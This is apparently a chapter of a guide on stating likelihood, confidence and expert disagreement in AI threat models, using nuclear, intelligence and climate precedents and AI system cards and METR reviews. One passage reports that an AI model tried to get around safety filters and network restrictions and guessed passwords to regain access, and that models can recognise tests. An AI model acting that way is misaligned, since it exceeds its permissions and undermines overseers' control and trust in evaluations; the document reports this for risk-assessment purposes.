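Two months later, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and began to restore the method's reputation. WASH-1400 had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and both occurred in the accident. Lewis and colleagues had complained the year before that the regulator's research and rules did not adequately reflect this finding. Commissions that investigated the accident called for more risk assessment.

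One accident can't validate a ranking of risks, let alone a probability. But the ranking was useful even though the total was unreliable, because it had already led engineers to correct a valve problem that they could not have identified from a general statement that reactors were very safe. The study had found that this problem was the main contributor to the risk of a core melt in one of its two reactors.

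Because the numbers were explicit, people could also argue about them. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* argued that the study's numbers were probably too pessimistic and that, if they were too optimistic, they were off by less than a factor of four. As the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI had an interest in this conclusion, but its claim was specific enough for others to check.

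### How AI methods treat uncertainty

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) does not transfer easily to AI. Wisakanto and colleagues, who adapted it, point out that engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as they can with a power grid, and that an AI system may fail in ways that no fault tree includes.

Their method therefore asks assessors to place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, rather than give exact probabilities. Assessors break a complicated scenario into smaller parts and estimate each using scales with reference examples. Because they record the basis for each estimate, readers can trace uncertainty along the chain of events. In the extortion case, a reader could follow the total of 16.2 back to the third step, and from there to an internal test with only a few attempts.

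The bands avoid false precision, but they can be too coarse for the decision. If one band covers 10 to 100 extortions a year, it contains 12.2, 16.2 and 19.8, so the developer can't tell from the band whether the number is above 15. The bands can also exaggerate differences. 6 and 16.2 fall into different bands, which makes the AI model's effect look like a tenfold increase when it is less than threefold. The authors could use bands to compare this threat with others and keep the detailed range for the threshold.

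Wisakanto and colleagues also stress that tests of AI models establish only a lower bound on their abilities. Testers who fail to get a model through a network may have given it poor instructions. This kind of error can only make the estimate for the third step too low, so the range should extend further upwards to allow for it. The error from a small number of attempts can go in either direction.

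For completeness uncertainty, they sort risks by whether assessors are aware of them and whether anyone understands them. This adds a useful category, the "unknown known", which is a risk that people understand but the assessment misses. Bribery would be one if the developer's fraud investigators understood it but the assessors never asked them. Interviewing more people would be enough to find it. For risks that nobody has foreseen, they recommend repeated assessment and an ample buffer, which resembles the regulators' safety margin.

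*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) classifies unresolved problems by cause. Experts may lack consensus, AI practice may conflict with established risk management, or organisations may fail to do what everyone already agrees on. This distinction is useful for an uncertainty record. If the extortion model lacks a range for its first step, the modellers can add one in an afternoon, but more careful drafting can't settle a dispute about whether companies learn.

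The review identifies completeness as a weak point but proposes no solutions. It finds that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations don't systematically list misuse scenarios. Ziosi and colleagues also include a good completeness statement, warning that their list is not exhaustive and that a short list of problems in one area may mean that researchers understand that area poorly, not that it is in good condition.

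### Do numbers inform or mislead?

Critics of numbers can point to 1975, when the nuclear regulator quoted a figure of one in five billion to the public. Its later letters mostly left out the uncertainties. The inputs for AI are weaker than those for reactors. Lewis and colleagues advised that where data are inadequate, analysts should state the limits of their knowledge and not feel pressed to quantify what they can't, except by giving bounds. One of them, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could add up the known and unknown accident sequences of a system as complex as a reactor with enough confidence to show that the risk of a core melt was well below the limit already set by experience.

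The same reviewers still wanted the regulator to use the method more widely. They considered subjective probabilities necessary and appropriate if analysts labelled them clearly. They gave the example of horse racing, where the odds reflect people's opinions but match the results remarkably well in the long run. However, people who set odds learn from every race, and the reviewers urged extra caution where there was no experience, as with the failure of a reactor's pressure vessel.

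Both conditions occur in the extortion case. Criminals try to steal logins every day, so an expert can base an estimate for the second step on some evidence. Nobody has yet watched companies adapt to this AI model, so an estimate of how fast they will learn is much closer to a guess. The threat model should give a number for the logins and show what happens under each assumption about learning. The total of 16.2 should appear only with its ranges, rival structure and omissions, even in a summary, which is the part most people read.

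Leaving out the numbers would not remove the problem. The developer still has to decide whether the risk is above its threshold, and if it publishes only the word "moderate", readers can't tell that the decision would change if the probability at the first step were 0.41 instead of 0.45.

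## Stating likelihood and confidence

A word such as "moderate" is also ambiguous, because it can describe either how probable something is or how good the evidence is. Likelihood is how probable the authors judge an event to be, and confidence is how good they think their basis for that judgment is.

Suppose two developers test whether their AI models can get the extortion group from a stolen login to the valuable files. One model succeeds in 200 of 1,000 attempts and the other in two of ten, so both developers put the chance at 20 per cent and write that their model is "unlikely to succeed". The developer that made ten attempts has far less evidence. If each made five more attempts and all of them succeeded, the rate in the large test would still be about 20 per cent (205 of 1,005), while the rate in the small one would rise to 47 per cent (7 of 15). Someone who reads only the word "unlikely"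 can't tell which judgment could change so easily.

### What people mean by "a serious possibility"

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies wrote in an estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, what odds they had in mind. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the questioner, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

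Kent only asked his own board, informally, about a single phrase, but the responses show that people can agree on a sentence without agreeing on the judgment. A larger survey, reported in Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to solve the problem with a table. They first attached odds to 11 phrases, but soon decided that the evidence in intelligence work could not support such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers instead and used only five grades. "Probable", for example, meant 75 per cent, give or take about 12 percentage points. They reserved "possible", without a modifier, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate.

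The agencies did not adopt the table. Kent called his opponents "poets" because they thought a writer could convey only a general sense of the odds, and one of them accused him of giving language a false precision. He conceded their best argument, that many readers are poets too and won't notice that a word has a fixed meaning.

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) also warns that readers may interpret the same likelihood term differently depending on how serious the consequences seem. Most AI threat models concern extreme harm, so writers can't assume that readers will take "unlikely" to mean the same chance as it would in a weather forecast. Framing matters too. A 10 per cent chance of dying sounds worse than a 90 per cent chance of surviving, so the note suggests giving both figures.

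According to Dhami (2018), people tend to prefer words to numbers when they describe their own uncertainty, and misunderstandings can compound when analysts rely on one another's reports. The simplest precaution is to print the number beside the word every time, because a scale at the back of the document helps only people who look it up.

### Directive 203

US intelligence agencies adopted common rules only after the failure over Iraq. A paper from about 2019 by the National Intelligence University, a US government college for intelligence officers, describes how this happened. The 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq stated levels of confidence without explaining them. In 2004 Congress required reviewers to check whether intelligence reports properly expressed their uncertainty or confidence, and in 2007 Intelligence Community Directive 203 required analysts to state their confidence and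 explain the basis for it.

The 2007 directive did not define the levels. Most agencies used "high", "moderate" and "low", but they disagreed about the criteria. All of them gave most weight to the quality of the sources, while some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. Senior officials who read the reports were confused when likelihood and confidence appeared in the same sentence.

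*Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), divides probabilities from 1 to 99 per cent into seven bands and gives each band two permitted terms. For instance, an event with a 20 to 45 per cent chance is "unlikely" or "improbable". ODNI strongly encourages analysts to keep to one set of terms. Analysts who mix the sets must tell readers that the paired terms mean the same thing.

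Analysts who state a confidence level must not put it in the same sentence as a likelihood. Some readers will take "We have low confidence that an attack is likely" to mean that an attack is improbable, when the analysts mean that it is probable but that their evidence is poor. Analysts should also explain what causes the uncertainty and how far the judgment depends on assumptions. Where appropriate, they should name signs that would change the judgment.

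ODNI still does not define the three confidence levels in the directive. The National Intelligence University found that agencies were issuing new guidance on them as late as December 2018 and that analysts seemed to use "moderate" by default.

It also raised a more basic objection, that the two scales are not really separate because the same factors affect both. Analysts can sensibly write that one country will probably invade another and state moderate confidence in that judgment. But it makes no sense to call an invasion almost certain and state low confidence, because evidence poor enough to warrant low confidence can't justify near certainty.

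This objection also applies to AI threat models, where authors may want to conclude from little evidence that a catastrophe is extremely improbable. They need some other reason for such a low figure, such as a long record showing that events of that type are rare. But a statement of confidence is still useful, because the tests with ten and 1,000 attempts gave the same likelihood, and only a statement of confidence would show readers that the figure from ten attempts could easily change.

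### The IPCC's evidence, agreement and likelihood

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives its authors more help with judging confidence. Under the 2010 guidance, they first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is generally most robust when several independent lines of good evidence support the same conclusion. They then rate the degree of agreement as low, medium or high.

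The ratings for evidence and agreement form a nine-square grid. Confidence rises with both, on a five-level scale from "very low" to "very high", but no formula converts a square into a level. Authors instead have to explain how they judged the evidence and agreement behind a finding, in what Mastrandrea and colleagues call a traceable account. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report those two ratings without assigning a confidence level.

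Likelihood has its own scale, which differs from the American one even where the words are identical.

| Term | Directive 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (IPCC: virtually certain) | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance (IPCC: about as likely as not) | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
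| Almost no chance (IPCC: exceptionally unlikely) | 1–5% | 0–1% |

American intelligence analysts call an event with a 40 per cent chance "unlikely", while IPCC authors call it "about as likely as not". The IPCC's bands also overlap, so its authors can call an event "likely" whether its chance is 70 or 99 per cent. Anyone who uses either set of words in a threat model therefore has to name the scale.

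The two systems differ most in when they call for a likelihood. ODNI expects analysts to explain both the likelihood and their confidence for every major judgment. IPCC authors usually give one or the other. They should state a likelihood only if their confidence is high or very high, and then they don't need to mention the confidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues also forbid authors to write "about as likely as not" when they mean they don't know, which is similar to Kent's rule about "possible".

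Groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, so Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each author write down an assessment before the discussion starts. Kent's board would have discovered its disagreement this way before publishing the estimate. Mastrandrea and colleagues also ask authors to report their certainty in each finding separately when one depends on another. In the extortion case, the authors could be fairly sure what the group would do with a stolen login but much less sure that it could steal one.

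Neither scale is much use for very small chances. Directive 203 has no term for anything below 1 per cent, and the IPCC's lowest term covers both one in a hundred and one in a million. A developer might release an AI model if the chance of catastrophe were one in a million, but not if it were one in a hundred. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a numerical range to any of the terms when there is enough information to give a range, and they encourage authors to describe improbable outcomes with severe effects.

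### One judgment in both systems

Assumption A2 in the extortion log is a one-in-five success rate. The authors based it on ten attempts and gave it low confidence. Suppose the testers agree on how to interpret the result.

| System | How the authors could state A2 |
|---|---|
| Directive 203 | Where a stolen login is not enough, the AI model is unlikely (about 20 per cent) to get the group to the valuable files. We have low confidence in this judgment because we made only ten attempts, two of which succeeded. |
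| IPCC | Where a stolen login is not enough, the AI model can sometimes get the group to the valuable files (limited evidence, high agreement, low confidence). |

The IPCC version includes no likelihood estimate because confidence is low. The guidance allows low-confidence findings only in areas of major concern, and A2 qualifies because the developer's decision depends on it.

The version based on Directive 203 is more useful for the release decision, mainly because it includes a number in brackets. "Very unlikely" covers 5 to 20 per cent, so readers could not tell from the phrase alone whether the estimate is above one in nine, the point at which the developer's decision changes. The estimate of 20 per cent is also on the border between "very unlikely" and "unlikely", so two careful authors could choose different words for it.

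With the IPCC version, nobody can copy a weak number into a summary and leave out the warning. Kent describes an older way of preventing this. His office once had to produce tables of how another country might divide a future stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. In case someone separated the tables from the text, the office printed a warning in red across them against using the numbers without the full caveats. People writing threat models can do the same by putting the confidence level and the reason for it in the same table cell as the figure.

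The IPCC approach is clearly better for the question of whether companies will learn to recognise the group's methods. The experts are evenly divided and have almost no evidence, so an IPCC author could write "limited evidence, low agreement" without giving a likelihood. An author who had to choose a likelihood term might write "roughly even chance", and readers would take that for an estimate of about 50 per cent.

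### Anthropic's "very low" and "low"

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) called the risk from misaligned AI "very low", but higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) called the risk "low".

Anthropic had changed the rating before it released Opus 5.5, though someone who compares only these two cards might conclude that Opus 5.5 is the more dangerous model. Three weeks earlier, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company said it now considered the risk low rather than very low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how AI models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, and referred readers to its August risk report. It then carried the new rating over to Opus 5.5.

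| Card | Rating | What Anthropic compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, 30 June | Very low | Higher than for previous Sonnet models |
| Claude Opus 5, 24 July | Very low | Higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Low | Previously very low |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September | Low | Unchanged from the August risk report |

The comparisons are useful because they show the direction of change even without numbers, but they don't all use the same baseline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 compares the model only with earlier and generally weaker models in the same family.

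The size of the risk is harder to work out. Anthropic's conclusion in the Opus 5 card gives no percentage or time period for "very low". "Risk" normally combines the chance of harm with its severity, so "very low risk" doesn't correspond to a likelihood term in either system. Readers who treated "very low" as the bottom band of Directive 203 would get a chance of 1 to 5 per cent, which would be alarming for a catastrophe and may be far more than Anthropic means.

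Anthropic also changed its wording of the harm between the cards. In July it rated the risk of "significantly harmful outcomes" that misaligned actions substantially enable, and in September it rated the risk of "catastrophic harm". Catastrophic harm is a narrower category, so taken literally, the change means the risk rose by more than the step from "very low" to "low" suggests. But Anthropic may have just shortened the phrase for a summary.

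Anthropic describes the basis for the July rating in some detail but does not grade it. It reports that Opus 5 occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions to finish a task. An earlier version of the model, after being accidentally logged out of a service, tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic also found elevated signs that the model could recognise tests, but thought this unlikely to have significantly undermined its conclusions. On confidence, the company states only that the model's ability to act covertly gives no reason to be less confident than it was in its assessments of earlier models, so readers would need to know how confident it was in those.

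The explanation for the September rating shows why the two scales should be separate. Greater uncertainty can be a proper reason to raise a likelihood. Suppose a company was sure that the chance of some harm was 1 per cent, and now thinks that 1 per cent and 9 per cent are equally plausible. Its overall estimate rises to 5 per cent. But the company could also have raised its estimate because it found evidence that the harm is more probable than it had thought. "Low rather than very low" fits both explanations, and they call for different responses. If the rise came from uncertainty, more testing might bring the estimate back to 1 per cent, while new evidence of danger would be a reason for stronger safeguards.

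The August risk report, which has its own section of definitions, uses likelihood terms more directly. Anthropic supports its claim that severe, undetected and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" with four other claims, two using the word "unlikely" and two using "somewhat unlikely". Four weaker statements can together support a stronger one. Suppose that, starting from even odds, each "unlikely" line of evidence would bring the chance down to 30 per cent on its own, and each "somewhat unlikely" line to 40 per cent. If the four lines are independent, their odds multiply to 3/7 × 3/7 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 1 to 12, which is a chance of roughly 7.5 per cent and counts as "very unlikely" in both systems.

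The result assumes that the lines of evidence are independent. If AI models can recognise when they are being tested, the same weakness could affect several of them, and the combined chance would be closer to 30 per cent. A separate statement of confidence would be the natural place to explain how much the lines of evidence overlap.

Comparisons with earlier documents can also mislead. In May, Anthropic (2026) concluded in the card for Claude Opus 4.8 that catastrophic risks from releasing the model remained "low" with its current safeguards. That conclusion covered chemical and biological weapons and automated AI research as well as misalignment. When it is compared with the later cards, risk appears to fall to "very low" in the summer and rise in September, but this does not show that the risk from misalignment fell after May.

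Comparing terms across companies is harder still. OpenAI's statement in August 2026 that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra is about what the model can do, while Anthropic's "low" is about the harm it expects once its safeguards are in place. A model could have critical capabilities and still pose a low risk with good enough safeguards, so readers can't use these terms to rank the two companies' models.

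Outside commentators may fill the gap with their own ratings. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi complains that OpenAI's card for that model is far shorter than Anthropic's, and judges the model "unlikely to pose new big risks". Anyone who repeats this judgment should attribute it to thezvi and not to OpenAI, because "unlikely" has no stated scale here either.

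## Recording dissent and unresolved disagreement

A single rating such as "low" can also hide disagreement among the people who agreed to publish it. Suppose the developer in the extortion case asks two experts how likely the group is to obtain an employee's login with the AI model's help. One says 0.80, which would mean 21.6 successful extortions a year. The other says 0.40, the same as without AI, which would mean 10.8. The threat model uses their average, 0.60, which gives 16.2, just above the threshold of 15.

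Neither expert believes that number. One thinks the group is far above the threshold, and the other thinks it is not above the threshold. The average also depends on which experts the developer asks. If a third expert had agreed with the lower figure, the average would have been about 0.53 and the result 14.4, which is below the threshold.

The developer still has to act on some number, and if it has no reason to trust one expert more than the other, the average of 16.2 is a reasonable expected value to use. But if it publishes only the average, readers will assume that the experts roughly agreed.

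### Facts, structure and acceptable risk

The two experts disagree about a fact, and the developer could learn a lot about it by sending AI-written test emails to companies that agree to take part. A colleague who expects companies to learn to recognise the group's methods disagrees about the structure of the threat model, and would reject the calculation even if everyone accepted its four probabilities. Someone else might accept the 16.2 but disagree about how much risk to tolerate, and think the threshold should be 20 because the AI model is so useful to legitimate users.

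People often mix these up, because someone who dislikes a decision can attack whichever number looks weakest. One check is to ask each person what they would recommend if the other side's figure were right. If the expert who said 0.40 would still oppose stronger safeguards at 0.80, someone with the authority to set the threshold has to settle the dispute, because testing emails won't. The record should name that person.

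When people disagree about how a threat model should be structured, its authors can calculate the result under each structure. Jackson and colleagues argue that analysts can be more confident when models built on different assumptions give similar results, and that when the results differ, analysts learn which assumptions matter most. Even when two models give very different totals, the same countermeasure can work best in both.

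The developer can run the same comparison on its two experts. The table shows the expected number of extortions if a safeguard completely removes the AI model's help at one step.

| Safeguard | Expert who says 0.80 | Expert who says 0.40 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6 | 10.8 | 16.2 |
| No help choosing companies | 14.4 | 7.2 | 10.8 |
| No help obtaining a login | 10.8 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
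| No help moving through the network | 18.0 | 9.0 | 13.5 |

Both experts prefer blocking help with choosing companies to blocking help with the network. They disagree about the login safeguard, which one considers the best of all and the other considers useless. Its average score is the same as that for blocking help with choosing companies, though neither expert believes the two are equally good. A developer that saw only the last column could spend its money on the wrong safeguard.

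### Ways to record a disagreement

Authors have several ways to put a disagreement on the record, and some survive summarising better than others.

| Form | What it preserves | What a summary usually keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Footnote | The objection, and often who made it | Nothing |
| Alternative view beside the main judgment | The objection and its reasons, where readers of the judgment will see them | "Some experts disagree" |
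| Minority report | A complete rival argument with its own conclusion | A mention that it exists |
| Individual estimates | How far apart people are and how many hold each view | The average, or at best a range |
| Named point on which the dispute turns | What the two sides would have to find out in order to agree | Often the whole point, because it is one sentence |

Even a prominent alternative view can disappear. In 2002 the State Department's two paragraphs on Iraq's nuclear programme shrank to the words "most analysts" in the public version. A named point is more durable but doesn't show how many people are on each side, so it works best together with the individual estimates. An entry for the extortion case could combine them like this:

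| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | With the AI model's help, how likely is the group to obtain an employee's login? |
| Figure in the threat model | 0.60, the average of two estimates. Result: 16.2, above the threshold of 15 |
| Expert A, email security | 0.80. Result: 21.6, above the threshold. The group writes to many employees and needs only one to respond |
| Expert B, criminal investigations | 0.40. Result: 10.8, below the threshold. The group's own emails already fool the employees who can be fooled |
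| Type of disagreement | Facts. Both experts accept the four steps and the threshold |
| Turning point | Whether the chance is above about 0.56, where the result reaches 15 |
| What would settle it | A trial comparing AI-written emails with the group's usual ones |
| Decision | The head of safety adds stronger safeguards. Expert B still disagrees |
| Line for summaries | About 16 extortions a year, above the threshold of 15. One of two experts estimates 11, below it |

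The authors should write the last line of the entry themselves, because someone will shorten the entry, and an editor who doesn't know the dispute will probably keep the 16 and drop the 11.

### The spread behind a median

Surveys of experts usually lead with the median, or middle, answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. The abstract of the study itself, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, leads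 with the same two medians.

The Institute's chart also shows a 95 per cent confidence interval around each median. The interval shows how precisely the survey estimated the median, but readers could easily mistake it for the range of expert opinion. With enough participants, the interval would be narrow even if they disagreed widely.

A later survey for the Institute found wide disagreement. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the answers of 77 people: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The question was similar, except that an outbreak causing $1 trillion in damage also counted. The median was again 0.3 per cent. A quarter of the participants put the risk at 0.005 per cent (one in 20,000) or less, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent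 or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

The participants also predicted the results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices, but their differences over the trial explained at most a small part of their disagreement about the outbreak risk. When they were asked to imagine a repeat in which novices with AI succeeded five times as often as those without, their median estimate of that risk rose only from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. The 15 people who predicted the real trial best still disagreed widely about the outbreak, with a quarter of them putting the risk at 0.01 per cent or below and a quarter at 0.725 per cent or above. Most of the disagreement is therefore probably about something else, perhaps how many people would try to cause an epidemic.

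Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2 per cent and the range became much narrower. But the experts had also seen each other's forecasts, so some may have moved their estimates towards the group's without learning anything new about epidemics. A record that keeps only the second round would make them look more united than they were when they answered independently.

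A pooled figure can also hide disagreement between professions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses older forecasts of the chance that, before 2100, a genetically engineered pandemic would kill more than 1 per cent of the population within a five-year period. The median biorisk expert gave 10.25 per cent, which was higher than the answers of about nine in ten superforecasters. When two groups are this far apart, the pooled median depends heavily on how many people from each group took part, so the two groups' medians should appear side by side.

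### How the US nuclear regulator handles objections

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has separate procedures for objections before and after a decision. Under its non-concurrence process, employees who have to sign off on a document can refuse and write down why. The managers responsible for the document reply in writing, and both statements stay in the record of the decision. If the agency has already adopted a position, an employee can submit a differing professional opinion. A panel reviews the opinion and includes someone from a list the employee proposed. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal. Employees can ask for the documents to be made public.

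Michael Peck, a former senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, submitted such an opinion in 2013. He argued that newly studied faults nearby could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that it should not run until its owner showed that the equipment would survive. The NRC rejected his opinion in 2014, and again on appeal. Its reviewers compared the shaking with a separate analysis of a larger earthquake, which they considered the right standard.

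Because both sides had to give reasons, readers can see that they disagreed more about which standard applied than about the earthquakes. A footnote recording only that one inspector considered the plant unsafe would not have shown this. The procedure's weakness is that the agency judges objections to its own decisions, so a rejected opinion may still be right.

An AI developer could adopt the written reply with almost no extra work. In the extortion case, Expert B would refuse to sign the threat model, and the head of safety would have to explain in writing why 0.60 was better than B's 0.40. If the developer later ran the email trial and the results supported B's figure, B could reopen the question without having to persuade the head of safety.

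### Consensus on the ice sheets

The IPCC tries to write findings that all of its authors can accept. In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued that this had hidden an important disagreement about sea level. The IPCC's report of that year projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range excluded future rapid changes in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because the models could not represent them well and scientists disagreed about their size. Oppenheimer and colleagues warned that such numbers become fixed in policymakers' minds, and wanted the IPCC to report the full range of expert views, including outlying ones.

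Susan Solomon and other IPCC report authors replied in 2008 that they had been open about the gap. They had noted in the heading above the range that it excluded rapid changes in ice flow, and had warned in the summary for policymakers that larger values could not be ruled out.

The reply is right that nobody concealed the omission, but policymakers still couldn't tell how much more sea-level rise the worried scientists expected. If the extortion experts followed the same approach, they could agree that the chance of obtaining a login is at least 0.40 and publish 10.8, with a note that this excludes help from AI-written emails. The note would be accurate, yet most readers would conclude that the group was below the threshold. In 2021 the IPCC handled the problem better. Beside its main projections, it showed a separate case in which the sea rises by nearly 2 metres by 2100 if emissions are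 very high and the ice sheets are unstable.

The *International AI Safety Report*, written by about 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes disagreements in words. Its January 2025 edition reports that some experts consider it implausible that people will lose control of AI systems, some consider it likely, and others think it has a modest likelihood but deserves attention because it would be so severe. Listing these views separately is more informative than a compromise, which could be mistaken for a shared view. However, readers can't tell whether "some" means three people or half the field, or what evidence would change the experts' minds.

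### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Outsiders rarely publish detailed responses to an AI developer's own judgment, but they have done so for Anthropic's risk reports. METR's first was its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic asks reviewers to assess the information and reasoning separately from whether they disagree with its key claims. Reviewers must also say whether any redacted passage matters to their disagreements, so that readers know whether they are missing part of the dispute.

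METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), for example, gives three separate ratings for Anthropic's claim that there was a very low risk of its Claude Opus 4.6 model, or a weaker one, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR rated the information sufficient and found "significant issues" with the reasoning, but agreed with the claim.

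METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but thought the original report had not established it. METR relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Writing only "METR agrees with Anthropic" would be accurate about the conclusion but would omit METR's objection to the report.

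METR also grades each objection by its effect on the main conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the conclusion, a significant issue creates real doubt about a claim but doesn't change the conclusion, and a critical issue probably would change it. Readers can therefore find the most serious objections without reading all of them. One significant issue concerns the structure of the threat model. Anthropic had argued that its AI model could not fully automate AI research, but METR replied that AI could speed up research dramatically while people still chose the research direction, and that this could be dangerous too.

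Other objections concern a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, the main evidence that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough. The company asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so someone who put the chance at 1 per cent had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 45 per cent.

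Five of the 16 participants at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted these five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the AI model on reflection. Its risk report then said that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR proposed saying that one participant had not answered directly and that the other 15 had put the chance below 50 per cent after follow-up, which is hardly longer and shows that some answers changed.

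METR published two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one that took into account corrections it expected from Anthropic. The updated version no longer counts the missing answer as an issue, although an appendix explains the change. METR (2026) tells readers to use the original, as METR (2026) did for its two reviews of an earlier report on sabotage by AI systems. This is a good rule, because a correct objection could otherwise disappear from the record once it led to a correction.

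Where Anthropic had answered a criticism privately, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) left the criticism in place and marked it "resolved by private correspondence". Readers can't check the answer, but they know that METR raised the criticism and that the answer satisfied it. METR marked its position on one of Anthropic's four central claims as "Uncertain", which it could not have done if it had been required to agree or disagree. It also said Anthropic should add to its list the assumption that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale.

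The arrangement still depends heavily on Anthropic. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and the company could veto publication of the whole R&D review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto. Outside review also isn't automatic. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) points out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 report but had not.

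### The costs of recording dissent

A record that lists two opposing views side by side can make one person's hunch look as well supported as everyone else's evidence. For example, the IPCC would mislead readers if it gave a lone sceptic of human-caused warming half a page in every chapter. The usual remedy is to state how many people hold each view, their expertise and their evidence.

Expertise is an imperfect guide, however. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the median virologist expected 30 per cent of novices to complete the central laboratory tasks without AI and 40 per cent with it. The superforecasters expected 8 and 16 per cent, still too high but much closer to the results. This was one trial and only 17 virologists, so it doesn't show that virologists are generally worse at such predictions. But it does support publishing each side's reasons and any record of past predictions,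 as well as job titles.

People can also use dissent to protect themselves. An employee who objects to every release will eventually be right about one, and can then point to the memo. Executives can publish an objection as proof of their openness and never answer it. Both are harder to do if objectors have to give their own estimate and say what would change their minds, and if the decision-maker has to reply. Expert B's estimate of 0.40 would qualify as a dissent because the email trial could prove it wrong, but "This may be worse than we think" would be too vague.

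The pressure on dissenters is harder to deal with. Naming a dissenter helps readers judge the objection, but it also lets managers know whom to blame for a delayed release. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic lets employees report possible breaches anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation and bars contracts that would stop them from raising safety concerns in public. These protections are valuable, but most are for people who report that the company has broken its rules. An employee who thinks an estimate should be 0.80 instead of 0.40 has no breach to report and may not want to be the one who holds up the launch.

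A developer can keep a dissenter's name in the internal record and publish only their field, as in the entry for Expert A and Expert B, but colleagues in a small team will guess who dissented. Collecting written estimates before any discussion also helps, because nobody then has to contradict a manager to give a high estimate.

Pressure can also come from the way a company checks the answers. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pushed the five employees hard, but it had only summaries of the conversations. It noted that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. Anthropic also contacted only employees whose answers implied more risk, so it would have missed any misunderstanding that made an answer too reassuring. It would be fairer to also question some of the people who gave reassuring answers, and to publish everyone's first and final answers.

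## Documenting "cannot rule out" findings and precautionary designations

A developer uses test results and expert opinions to make one of three findings about whether its AI model has reached a capability threshold: the model is clearly below it (ruled out), the evidence doesn't settle the question (not ruled out), or the model is at or above it (reached). Findings for the same model can differ by capability. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI ruled out that this coding model had reached its "High" level for AI self-improvement, which means matching a good mid-career research engineer. It could not rule out that the model had reached High for cybersecurity. Seven months later, OpenAI found that another model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached "Critical", the cybersecurity level above High.

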